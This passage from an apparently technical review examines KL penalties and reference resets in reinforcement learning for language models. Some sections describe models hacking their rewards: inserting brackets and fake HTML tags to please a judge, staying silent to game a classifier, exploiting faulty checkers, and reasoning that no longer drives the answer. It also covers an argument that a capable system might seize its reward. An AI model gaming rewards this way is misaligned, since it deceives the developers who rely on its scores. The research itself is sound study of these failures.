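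In that study, the penalty worked as a stabilizer in practice. A penalty against a frozen reference also changes the optimum, but a collapsed policy is not optimal with or without it, so the penalty prevented a failure of optimization.

A small penalty does not always prevent collapse. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tested a penalty in the reward with β = 0.001 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K with very stale samples. Training still collapsed, and the best accuracy before the collapse was lower than without the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* had found that a penalty in the reward could stabilize training on stale samples. The results may differ because the coefficients in that paper's main tests were at least 50 times as large.

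Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA compared several ways of preventing entropy collapse. In plain GRPO with no penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did DAPO's looser upper clipping limit and a bonus that rewarded entropy whenever it fell below a target, so a reference model is only one way to keep outputs varied. Their final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's clipping. They measured the penalty's effect on entropy rather than accuracy, and in their clipping tests, one setting that raised entropy did not improve learning.

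### Resetting the reference

Periodically resetting the reference model is a compromise between keeping it frozen and having none. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) used resets to keep a small model improving over a very long training run.

Liu, Diao and colleagues give two reasons for resetting the reference. A frozen reference penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones, and the KL term can grow to dominate the loss during training, so that the policy almost stops learning. Their k3 estimate of the KL may explain how the term can dominate even at a β of 0.0001. If the reference makes a sampled token 100,000 times as likely as the policy does, that token adds about 10 to the penalty, which is ten times the reward for a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

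They reset the reference when performance on a separate set of problems fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule as DeepSeek did. What they call a hard reset makes the current policy the new reference and clears the optimizer's running record of past gradients, which the optimizer uses to set the size and direction of updates.

The full recipe had eight runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Training became unstable toward the end of the first run, and performance on competitive programming problems dropped sharply when it continued. After a hard reset, the model kept improving in a second run with the same settings. Later runs also introduced new kinds of problems, penalized responses that failed to end properly, doubled the number of responses per question or allowed longer responses. By the end, the model had gained an average of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8%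 on logic puzzles.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from changing the reference. The first and second runs give the cleanest comparison because their settings were the same, but resetting the optimizer state could have restored stability by itself. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to test each change without the other.

### Resets compared with a shrinking β

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly. They used RLHF to train four small models to summarize Reddit posts, with a proxy reward model providing the training reward. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a "gold" reward model replaced human judgment. The table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's summary above the dataset's reference summary.

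| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a great deal. The smaller Pythia model with resets even beat the larger one without them.

Resets outperformed every lower fixed value of β that the team tried on the smaller Pythia model. The team tested lower values because, under exact optimization, i rounds at β end at the same policy as one round at β/i, so resets might have helped only by weakening a penalty that was too strong.

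They then tried keeping the reference fixed and shrinking the penalty coefficient to β/i in round i. If every round reaches its optimum, this schedule has the same best policy in each round as resetting the reference. In the second round of the three-answer example, a reset measures divergence from the first round's policy with a coefficient of 1, while the schedule measures it from the original reference with a coefficient of 0.5. Under both methods, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

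The two methods have even more in common than their optimum. Write π₀ for the original reference and π₁ for the exact optimum of the first round. Substituting the formula for π₁ into the second round's objective after a reset gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₁) = 2 · ( E_π[r] − (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + constant

The expression in the large brackets is the schedule's objective, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order and their gradients point in the same direction everywhere. In round i, the reset gradient is i times as large as the schedule's, but Adam, the optimizer used in these experiments, largely cancels out this difference. In the ideal case, the two methods would pass through nearly the same policies during training and reach the same final policy.

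In practice, the shrinking penalty clearly beat a constant one, but resets did better still. Because the ideal versions of resets and the shrinking penalty are nearly identical, the gap between them must come from some way in which real training departs from the ideal.

The most important departure is probably that real rounds do not end exactly at their optimum. A reset ties the next round to the policy that training actually reached, while a shrinking penalty has the same effect as tying it to the policy that perfect training would have reached. If the actual policy has a good property that the formula doesn't capture, only a reset helps preserve it.

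Ackermann and colleagues believe that this property is flatness. In their view, reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy score, where a small change to the policy would lower the score a lot. In each round, the proxy score rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued, the gradient shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. A reset then keeps the next round close to this region. Allowing more steps between resets generally improved the results, which fits this account. NVIDIA resets when progress stalls, which might therefore sometimes be too early, at least with a learned reward. The mathematical argument for flatness is less secure, because it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens.

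The way KL is estimated may also contribute. The training code put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's usual k3 estimate gives the gradient of the reversed KL. For that divergence, the reset and the schedule no longer have exactly the same optimum. In the three-answer example, the second round gives C a probability of 0.73 with the reset and 0.71 with the schedule. This gap is small but could be larger for real responses with many tokens.

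The team set β to 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, so that five rounds with resets should match training without them. The proxy scores were similar around the point where the team expected them to meet, but the gold score was much higher with resets. The ideal optimum was therefore a good predictor of the reward that training maximized but a poor predictor of the summaries' true quality. Gao and colleagues had found that the gold score depended only on the KL from the initial policy, whether or not training used a penalty. With resets, the gold score at a given KL was higher, so the path of training can affect quality as well as speed.

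Resetting the reference model does not always work better than keeping it fixed. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, using three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. They also tested gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients directly and uses no reference model.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
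| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat a fixed reference only for the smallest model, and by half a point. Gradient regularization had the highest win rate at every size. It also beat the KL penalty in all four GSM8K comparisons, including those with a language model as the judge. If resets work because of flatness, developers may be able to get the same benefit without measuring divergence from any earlier model.

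## What removing the penalty changes in the trained model

Removing the KL penalty changes the optimal policy by an amount that depends on the reward and the penalty coefficient β. With a right-or-wrong reward and the tiny coefficients common in reasoning recipes, the penalty has little effect on the optimal policy beyond how it distributes probability among correct answers. With a learned reward, removing the penalty can cause training to ruin a model it would otherwise have improved.

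### A tiny penalty as a tie-breaker

Suppose a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. As in the tied three-answer example, all policies that are always correct are then equally good without a penalty, while any positive β keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Marc Dymetman shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct, which is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer.

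In Dymetman's example, a question has five possible answers and only the first three are correct.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Accuracy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 73% | 0.11 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 99% | 0.65 |
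| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

The last two policies earn the same reward. At β = 0.001, DeepSeek's coefficient for R1-Zero, their penalties differ by only 0.0016, but perfect optimization would still select the policy with the smaller penalty.

The accuracy of the optimum depends on both β and the reference model. The optimum reaches 90% accuracy at β = 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. At β = 0.001, the optimum is almost always correct on any problem where the reference has even a small chance of success. If such a small penalty lowers accuracy in practice, the cause must be the path of training or the limits of the network.

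### Why trained models settle on a few answers

In practice, models often lose variety when they train on right-or-wrong rewards. Dymetman points to growing evidence that they become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts. With many attempts, they sometimes do worse than the model they started from.

One cause is the way gradient training works. In the five-answer example, exact gradient ascent on the network's score for each answer, with no penalty, reaches 99% accuracy with the three correct answers at about 4%, 78% and 17%. Answer 2 gains the most because it starts as the most common correct answer, and its share keeps growing with further training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure toward a single answer to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and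 argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. A KL term is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, and can be used only to set how close the policy stays to the reference.

Another cause is that a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. For any two policies, the difference in penalized score is

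difference in accuracy − β · (difference in KL from the reference)

As β shrinks, accuracy matters more relative to the KL penalty. Dymetman compares a policy that is 93% accurate and keeps nearly the ideal proportions with one that is 98% accurate but gives answer 3 in 88% of cases. Below a β of about 0.064, the second policy scores higher. The ideal policy would beat both, but a network may not be able to reach it, because reproducing the reference's proportions over all correct responses requires coordinating the choice of every token, which is harder than memorizing one correct response.

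He demonstrates this with a toy language model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the third token from the second alone, so it cannot copy the first directly, but it can still succeed by writing the same token three times.

| β | Sequences the best policy found gives most often |
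|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The ideal policy gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that do not repeat a single token. At small β, the trained policy almost never produces them. Its total variation distance from the ideal policy is about 0.67, although the same network can represent a policy at a distance of 0.37. So a tiny penalty preserves variety only if the network can represent a varied policy that is also accurate. The toy example is far more limited than a real language model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction.

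Less regularization can still give better accuracy. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics with several values of β, and lower values gave higher accuracy and more stable training. Their reference was a sharpened version of the original model, which gives even more probability to responses that were already likely. When they rewarded only likelihood under the original model, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a standard test peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because the most likely responses tend to be very short. The comparison of β values is therefore only indirect evidence about the usual penalty. They also measured accuracy on single attempts, which can rise while the variety of responses falls.

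### The closeness that remains without a penalty

Training without a KL penalty could in principle produce any model that earns full reward. In experiments, the trained model usually stays much closer to the original than a model trained to imitate examples does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, comparing supervised fine-tuning on each task with GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare the methods at equal performance on the new task, then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. The old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new one improved under GRPO, while under supervised fine-tuning each gain on the new task came with a loss elsewhere, most sharply in mathematics.

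To find out why, they built a problem small enough to train to completion. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. How much the network forgot of an earlier task, recognizing clothes, closely tracked KL(π₀ ‖ π) measured on the new task, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. A curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. When the network imitated labels chosen to minimize the KL, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning, so the resulting distribution mattered more than the training method.

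Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the smaller KL. It is on-policy (it trains on the current policy's own responses), and it makes wrong responses less likely as well as making right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two separately and found that on-policy training was the important difference. A method that used only correct responses from the current policy behaved like GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong responses from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

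They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients without a penalty converge to the fully accurate policy closest to the starting model. In the five-answer example, that is the policy in the table's β-to-zero row. The proof uses an idealized form of training that alternates between two exact steps, keeping only the correct responses and then fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path, which is why it gave answer 2 so often. The theorem explains why training tends toward solutions near the starting model, but it does not guarantee that training without a penalty preserves variety.

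Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. After training a model on one task, they measured its average accuracy loss on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
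|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

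These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues repeated them without the penalty and found a similar balance of gains and losses, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. So the penalty mostly does not explain why models forget so little during reinforcement learning. Models also forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning when they wrote fresh training examples at the start of each pass through the data, which again suggests that on-policy training reduces forgetting.

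Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. The result is surprising because penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the policy's KL from the tilted reference, an order of KL that tolerates dropping old responses. If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old target to reach a new one, and reinforcement learning does forget slightly more. If the policy already has separate humps for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning can move the new hump and leave the old one almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old hump to cover the target. When they put the target farther away, reinforcement learning began to forget too.

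The two teams disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, tasks and methods, which means KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For example, a small Qwen model that learned general knowledge from its own correct answers had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it learned from another model's answers, it had a KL of 9.2 but lost only 11.9 points. KL on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace testing the abilities that developers want to keep.

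Without a penalty, there is also nothing in the objective to pull the model back if it keeps drifting from the original. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0 in which KL from the original model first rises and then fluctuates while the reward keeps climbing. He considers this healthy.

### When a KL penalty protects against reward errors

If the reward is wrong, staying close to the original model may be more important than preserving old skills. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as the true value plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty can make up for the error depends on how often the error is extremely large.

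A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Suppose a policy makes responses with a reward above some threshold t more common, just enough to raise the average reward by about 10 or more. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare those responses were under the reference model.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the original chance was 1/t² | KL if the original chance was e⁻ᵗ |
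|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail (1/t²), the required KL falls toward zero as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL. If the extreme rewards come from errors, this policy may be no better in true value than the original model. No choice of β rules it out, because the sum Z in the tilted-reference formula is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward and the penalized objective therefore has no finite optimum.

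If the reward model's error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks. Developers could then safely weaken the penalty. However, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates confident writing makes errors that depend on what the policy writes.

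Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models. The scores of responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with the highest possible scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore showed no sign of the catastrophic case, although light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even with heavy tails, the outcome would depend on which high-scoring policy training found. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers cap KL or adjust β to reach a KL target, because a policy could then raise its reward by making a few exploits more extreme without becoming more useful.

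Right-or-wrong rewards avoid heavy tails because no response can score above 1, but the checker can still make mistakes. Suppose it accepts a trick that the reference model uses one time in a million. The penalty preserves the relative proportions of accepted responses, so if the reference solves the problem honestly 20% of the time, the ideal policy at a tiny β uses the trick only about five times in a million. If the reference solves it honestly one time in a billion, the ideal policy uses the trick 99.9% of the time. The penalty therefore protects against the trick on problems the model could already solve, but gives almost no protection on the hard problems that developers most want it to learn. If the trick earns a higher reward than an honest answer, the ideal policy at a small enough β favors the trick on easy problems too.

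### Limits of staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, raise a problem that does not depend on extreme rewards. The reference model usually imitates human text, but imperfectly. Its training leads it to give reasonable probability to what people do, but does not ensure that it gives negligible probability to things they would never do. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model and still behave very differently from people.

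Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and change it so that people act as before until some new event happens and pursue high reward from then on.
2. The event has never happened, so the data fit both hypotheses equally well.
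3. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator still gives the changed version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore has a total KL from the imitator of at most about 0.69 · Δ nats, however long it continues.

The KL can be small if the event, the reward and the required level of reward are all simple to describe. With Δ = 30, for example, a KL budget of 21 nats would permit near-maximal reward for the rest of the policy's existence. More training data does little to prevent this, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Near-maximal reward is a concern because the reward may be faulty, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable system might reach that level by taking control of the reward.

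They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model played a student talking to a teacher, and a policy trained with PPO chose the teacher's words. The reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Instead of a penalty, they used a hard limit on the total KL from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation.

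With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit more empty exchanges into the conversation. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After those, untrained Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated untrained Mixtral's conversations above those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

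A KL of 10 nats corresponds to an average likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, which suggests the policy was closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral imitates. In longer conversations with the same total KL of 20 nats, the share of empty replies rose even though the average KL per token fell. Developers who monitor KL per token could miss such a change.

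The experiment shows that a policy can use a small KL budget to switch permanently to simple, unhelpful behavior. It did not test whether behavior that earns near-maximal reward generally has a short description, and Mixtral is far from the ideal imitator in the theorem. The argument also does not show that KL is a worse limit than the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance would fail even with a perfect reference, whereas a finite KL limit at least rules out actions that the reference gives zero probability. They propose a more cautious reference, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it and, with the remaining probability, asks a person for help.

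### What happened when models exploited the reward

In a more practical test, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to answer mathematics questions, with a language model scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the policy learned to raise its scores by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Its scores rose steeply, while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The KL penalty prevented this collapse in the larger policy but helped the smaller one only a little.

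Gradient regularization reached higher final accuracy than the KL penalty at both sizes, 67.8% against 55.5% at one and 41.0% against 24.2% at the other. It subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the reward's gradient from the objective. To estimate the effect of this term, the program computes the gradient, moves the network's parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. This slowed each update, from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one setup, but generating the responses took much longer, at 7.4 seconds.

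The method steers training away from the sharp peaks in the reward that Ackermann and colleagues associate with reward hacking. For example, an odd bracket can change a judge's score without changing the quality of the answer. In their runs, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. But if the reward is wrong over a broad region, the method could steer the policy into that region, and the small gradient there would be falsely reassuring.

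Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model also exploited rule-based rewards. On grade-school problems, the reward scored both correct answers and correct formatting. The model focused too much on formatting, which was easier to learn, and ended with lower accuracy. Gradient regularization raised accuracy by about four points, to 56.2%, with slightly worse formatting, while the KL penalty lowered accuracy.

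On a harder set of mathematics problems, the model trained without the penalty lost some of its early gains. The table groups questions by the original model's accuracy on their category and shows the trained model's accuracy after 250 and 1,000 steps.

| Original accuracy | No regularization | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2% → 14.3% | 15.4% → 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% → 37.6% | 39.8% → 41.8% |
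| 40–60% | 57.7% → 56.2% | 57.9% → 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% → 73.9% | 75.7% → 76.5% |
| Above 80% | 87.0% → 87.9% | 87.9% → 89.2% |

Without regularization, only the easiest group of problems kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. It could also be over-training on problems for which the model already produces many correct responses. The comparison had no run with a KL penalty, so it shows that some regularization helped but not that a reference model was necessary.

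Another approach changes the reward instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true rewards differ from the learned ones by up to a set amount. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy for the true rewards. This policy picks the highest-scoring response if the learned reward is reliable, and spreads its probability more widely as the reward becomes less reliable. The method uses KL only to measure drift and set the size of the assumed error. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

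### Readability of the reasoning

People who monitor a reasoning model need to read its reasoning, and a penalty that keeps the text close to ordinary language might help. There appears to be no published experiment that trains the same model with and without the penalty and directly measures how readable its reasoning is. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages despite its penalty, but the penalty was extremely weak and DeepSeek updated the reference model during training.

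The closest evidence comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which studies training that rewards the model's own certainty without checking its answers. Such training tends to make responses collapse into short, repetitive patterns. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 kept responses longer and more varied, but it only delayed the collapse and did not substantially improve final accuracy on code problems. Length and variety are also poor measures of readability, since a long, varied text can still be incomprehensible.

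With a KL penalty, a model's reasoning might still look normal but no longer determine its answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known answers, where a response earns a reward for matching the most common answer in its group. GRPO adds up the KL penalty over all tokens. If each of 1,000 reasoning tokens becomes 25% more likely than under the reference, the k3 estimates add up to about 23. Raising a one-token answer from 10% to near certainty adds only about 1.4. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it with the smallest penalty by settling on one answer and leaving the reasoning almost unchanged.

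## Whether the penalized objective ranks outcomes or policies

Most goals rank outcomes. A chess player prefers a win to a draw, and judges a strategy by how often it leads to each. Reinforcement learning without a penalty works the same way, because a policy's score is the average reward of its responses. A KL penalty against a fixed reference makes the score also depend on the policy's probabilities, so two policies can score differently even if all their responses earn the same reward. Part of the penalty is a preference for some responses over others, and the rest is a preference for spreading probability across responses, which no ranking of responses can reproduce.

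### Splitting the penalty

The KL divergence averages ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, so the penalty splits exactly in two:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E_π[ln π_ref(y)] + β · H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) · ln π(y). It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and highest for one that gives all responses equally often. The full objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[r(y) + β · ln π_ref(y)] + β · H(π)

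The expression in square brackets gives each response a fixed number, its reward minus a deduction for being unlikely under the reference. This is an ordinary utility over responses, and a designer could write it into the reward function. The entropy differs because it averages −ln π(y), which changes with the policy under evaluation.

The table shows the utilities in the three-answer example at β = 1.

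| Answer | Reward | ln π_ref | Utility | Probability in the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | −1.39 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| C | 2 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.21 |

Dropping the entropy term changes the best policy from the tilted reference, which gives all three answers, to one that always gives A, which earns no reward but is very common under the reference. In general, the best policy without the entropy term always gives the tilted reference's single most likely response. For text this could be a drastic change, since Mittal and colleagues found that the most likely responses tend to be very short.

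A simple example shows that the entropy term cannot be a utility over responses. Suppose a prompt asks for a color, red and blue both earn the reward r, and the reference gives each half the time. At β = 1, a policy that always answers red has a KL of ln 2, or about 0.69, so it scores r − 0.69, as does a policy that always answers blue. A policy that gives each answer half the time matches the reference and scores r, but under a utility over responses it would score the average of the other two policies, r − 0.69.

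If a utility over answers produced this ranking, the coin toss would be worth the average of red's utility and blue's. An average can't be higher than both, so no such utility exists. For the same reason, some policy that always gives the same answer will do at least as well as any mixed policy, so no utility over answers can make a mixed policy the only best one.

Choosing between two policies by tossing a fair coin scores at most β · ln 2 more than the average of their two scores, however different the policies are. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 for R1-Zero, which makes this limit about 0.0007, so the advantage of mixing matters only when rewards are almost tied.

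### The independence axiom

The independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out this preference for mixing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that someone's preferences among lotteries fit an expected utility exactly when they cover every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, involve no sudden jumps and satisfy independence. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery L to lottery M must still prefer L after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. The argument for this axiom is that the third lottery is equally likely either way, so only the difference between L and M should count.

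The violation appears if the reward for blue rises by 0.1. Always answering blue then scores r − 0.59, which is better than the r − 0.69 for always answering red. If each policy is now mixed half and half with always answering blue, always red becomes a fair coin toss, which scores r + 0.05, while always blue stays at r − 0.59. Mixing both policies with the same policy has reversed the preference.

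The penalized objective meets the other three conditions. It gives every policy a single number, so it can compare any two policies and its rankings are never circular. The number also changes continuously with the policy's probabilities, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

The penalty rewards randomness in the policy's choice on each prompt, but not variety across prompts. Suppose each prompt includes a random digit, which the reference ignores. One policy answers red if the digit is even and blue if it is odd. Another ignores the digit and picks red or blue at random with equal probability. Both answer red half the time, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell the policies apart. But the prompt fully determines the first policy's answer, so that policy scores r − 0.69, while the second scores r.

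### How regularized objectives compare with others

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. One of them, regularized reinforcement learning, takes the reward at each step and subtracts a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities at that step. Another assigns a number to each complete history of situations and actions and scores a policy by the average of those numbers, which is expected utility applied to histories.

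They prove that regularized objectives can produce rankings that no utility over histories can. Their example resembles the red and blue one, but their entropy term has the opposite sign, so mixing scores worse than either pure policy. The proof works for both signs because a mixture's expected utility is an average of the pure policies' expected utilities, and an average can't be higher or lower than both.

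Their regularizer is the same function of the probabilities in every context, whereas a KL penalty compares the policy with a reference whose probabilities change with the context. Splitting the penalty into two terms removes this difference. The reward can depend on the context, so β · ln π_ref can be added to it, and the remaining term is β times the entropy, which has the same formula in every context. This works if the reference gives every possible response some probability, as a language model does. Their definition also discounts later steps, which language-model training usually does not, but discounting makes no difference if the whole response counts as one action.

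Subramani and colleagues also prove that the full probability distribution over histories determines a policy's regularized score, so what the policy would do in situations it never reaches has no effect. In that broad sense, the penalized objective still ranks policies by what happens, but it scores the whole distribution at once instead of scoring each history and averaging.

Regularized objectives also can't express some preferences, because they add up scores from each situation separately. They can't express a preference for taking different actions in two situations regardless of which action is taken in which. Nor can they express a general preference for consistency. Suppose designers want a model to use either British spelling in every answer or American spelling in every answer, but not a mixture. With two prompts, preferring all-British to a mixture with American spelling only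 on the second prompt requires scoring British spelling higher on that prompt, while preferring all-American to the reverse mixture requires scoring American spelling higher on the same prompt. The objective can't do both. An objective that applies a nonlinear function to the average reward can express some rankings of this kind, but it can't express every ranking that a regularized objective can.

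Subramani and colleagues ask whether an objective that violates independence can be reasonable, but they do not settle the question. They note that if rationality requires independence, there may be little to gain from going beyond utilities over histories. Other researchers have found reasons why a sensible decision-maker might act as if it had a KL penalty, and in some of these cases the decision-maker cares only about outcomes.

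### Hedging against wrong rewards

A decision-maker who doubts the stated rewards may spread its choices to avoid relying on any one of them. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that the penalized objective is equivalent to a game with an imaginary opponent. The decision-maker picks a policy, and the opponent then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response to make the policy's average reward as low as possible:

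max over π of [ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] = max over π of min over Δ of E_π[r(y) − Δ(y)]

The opponent subtracts Δ(y) from the reward of each response y and must keep Σ π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) at or below 1. It can therefore lower some rewards only by raising others, and it can lower a response's reward much further if that response is rare under π_ref. Its best move is Δ(y) = β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is the amount RLHF subtracts from the reward.

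In the three-answer example at β = 1, the opponent's best reply to the tilted reference is to raise A's reward by 0.56 and lower B's by 0.44 and C's by 1.44. All three answers are then worth 0.56, so the decision-maker has no reason to prefer any of them. Against a policy that always gives C, the opponent could lower C's reward by 3.0, to −1.0. Mixing answers protects the decision-maker from the opponent, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

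A policy's average reward is at least its penalized score under any change the opponent is permitted to make, so the tilted reference's average reward is at least 0.56. The decision-maker in this account cares only about outcomes and randomizes because it does not know their true value.

The strength of the guarantee depends on β. At β = 0.001, the opponent can reduce the reward of a response that the reference gives once in a billion tries by at most 0.02. If a checker gives such a response 1 when it deserves 0, the error is about 50 times as large, and covering it would take a β of about 0.05. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the reference's usual responses deserve much lower rewards than they get, because no permitted change can lower the reference's own average reward.

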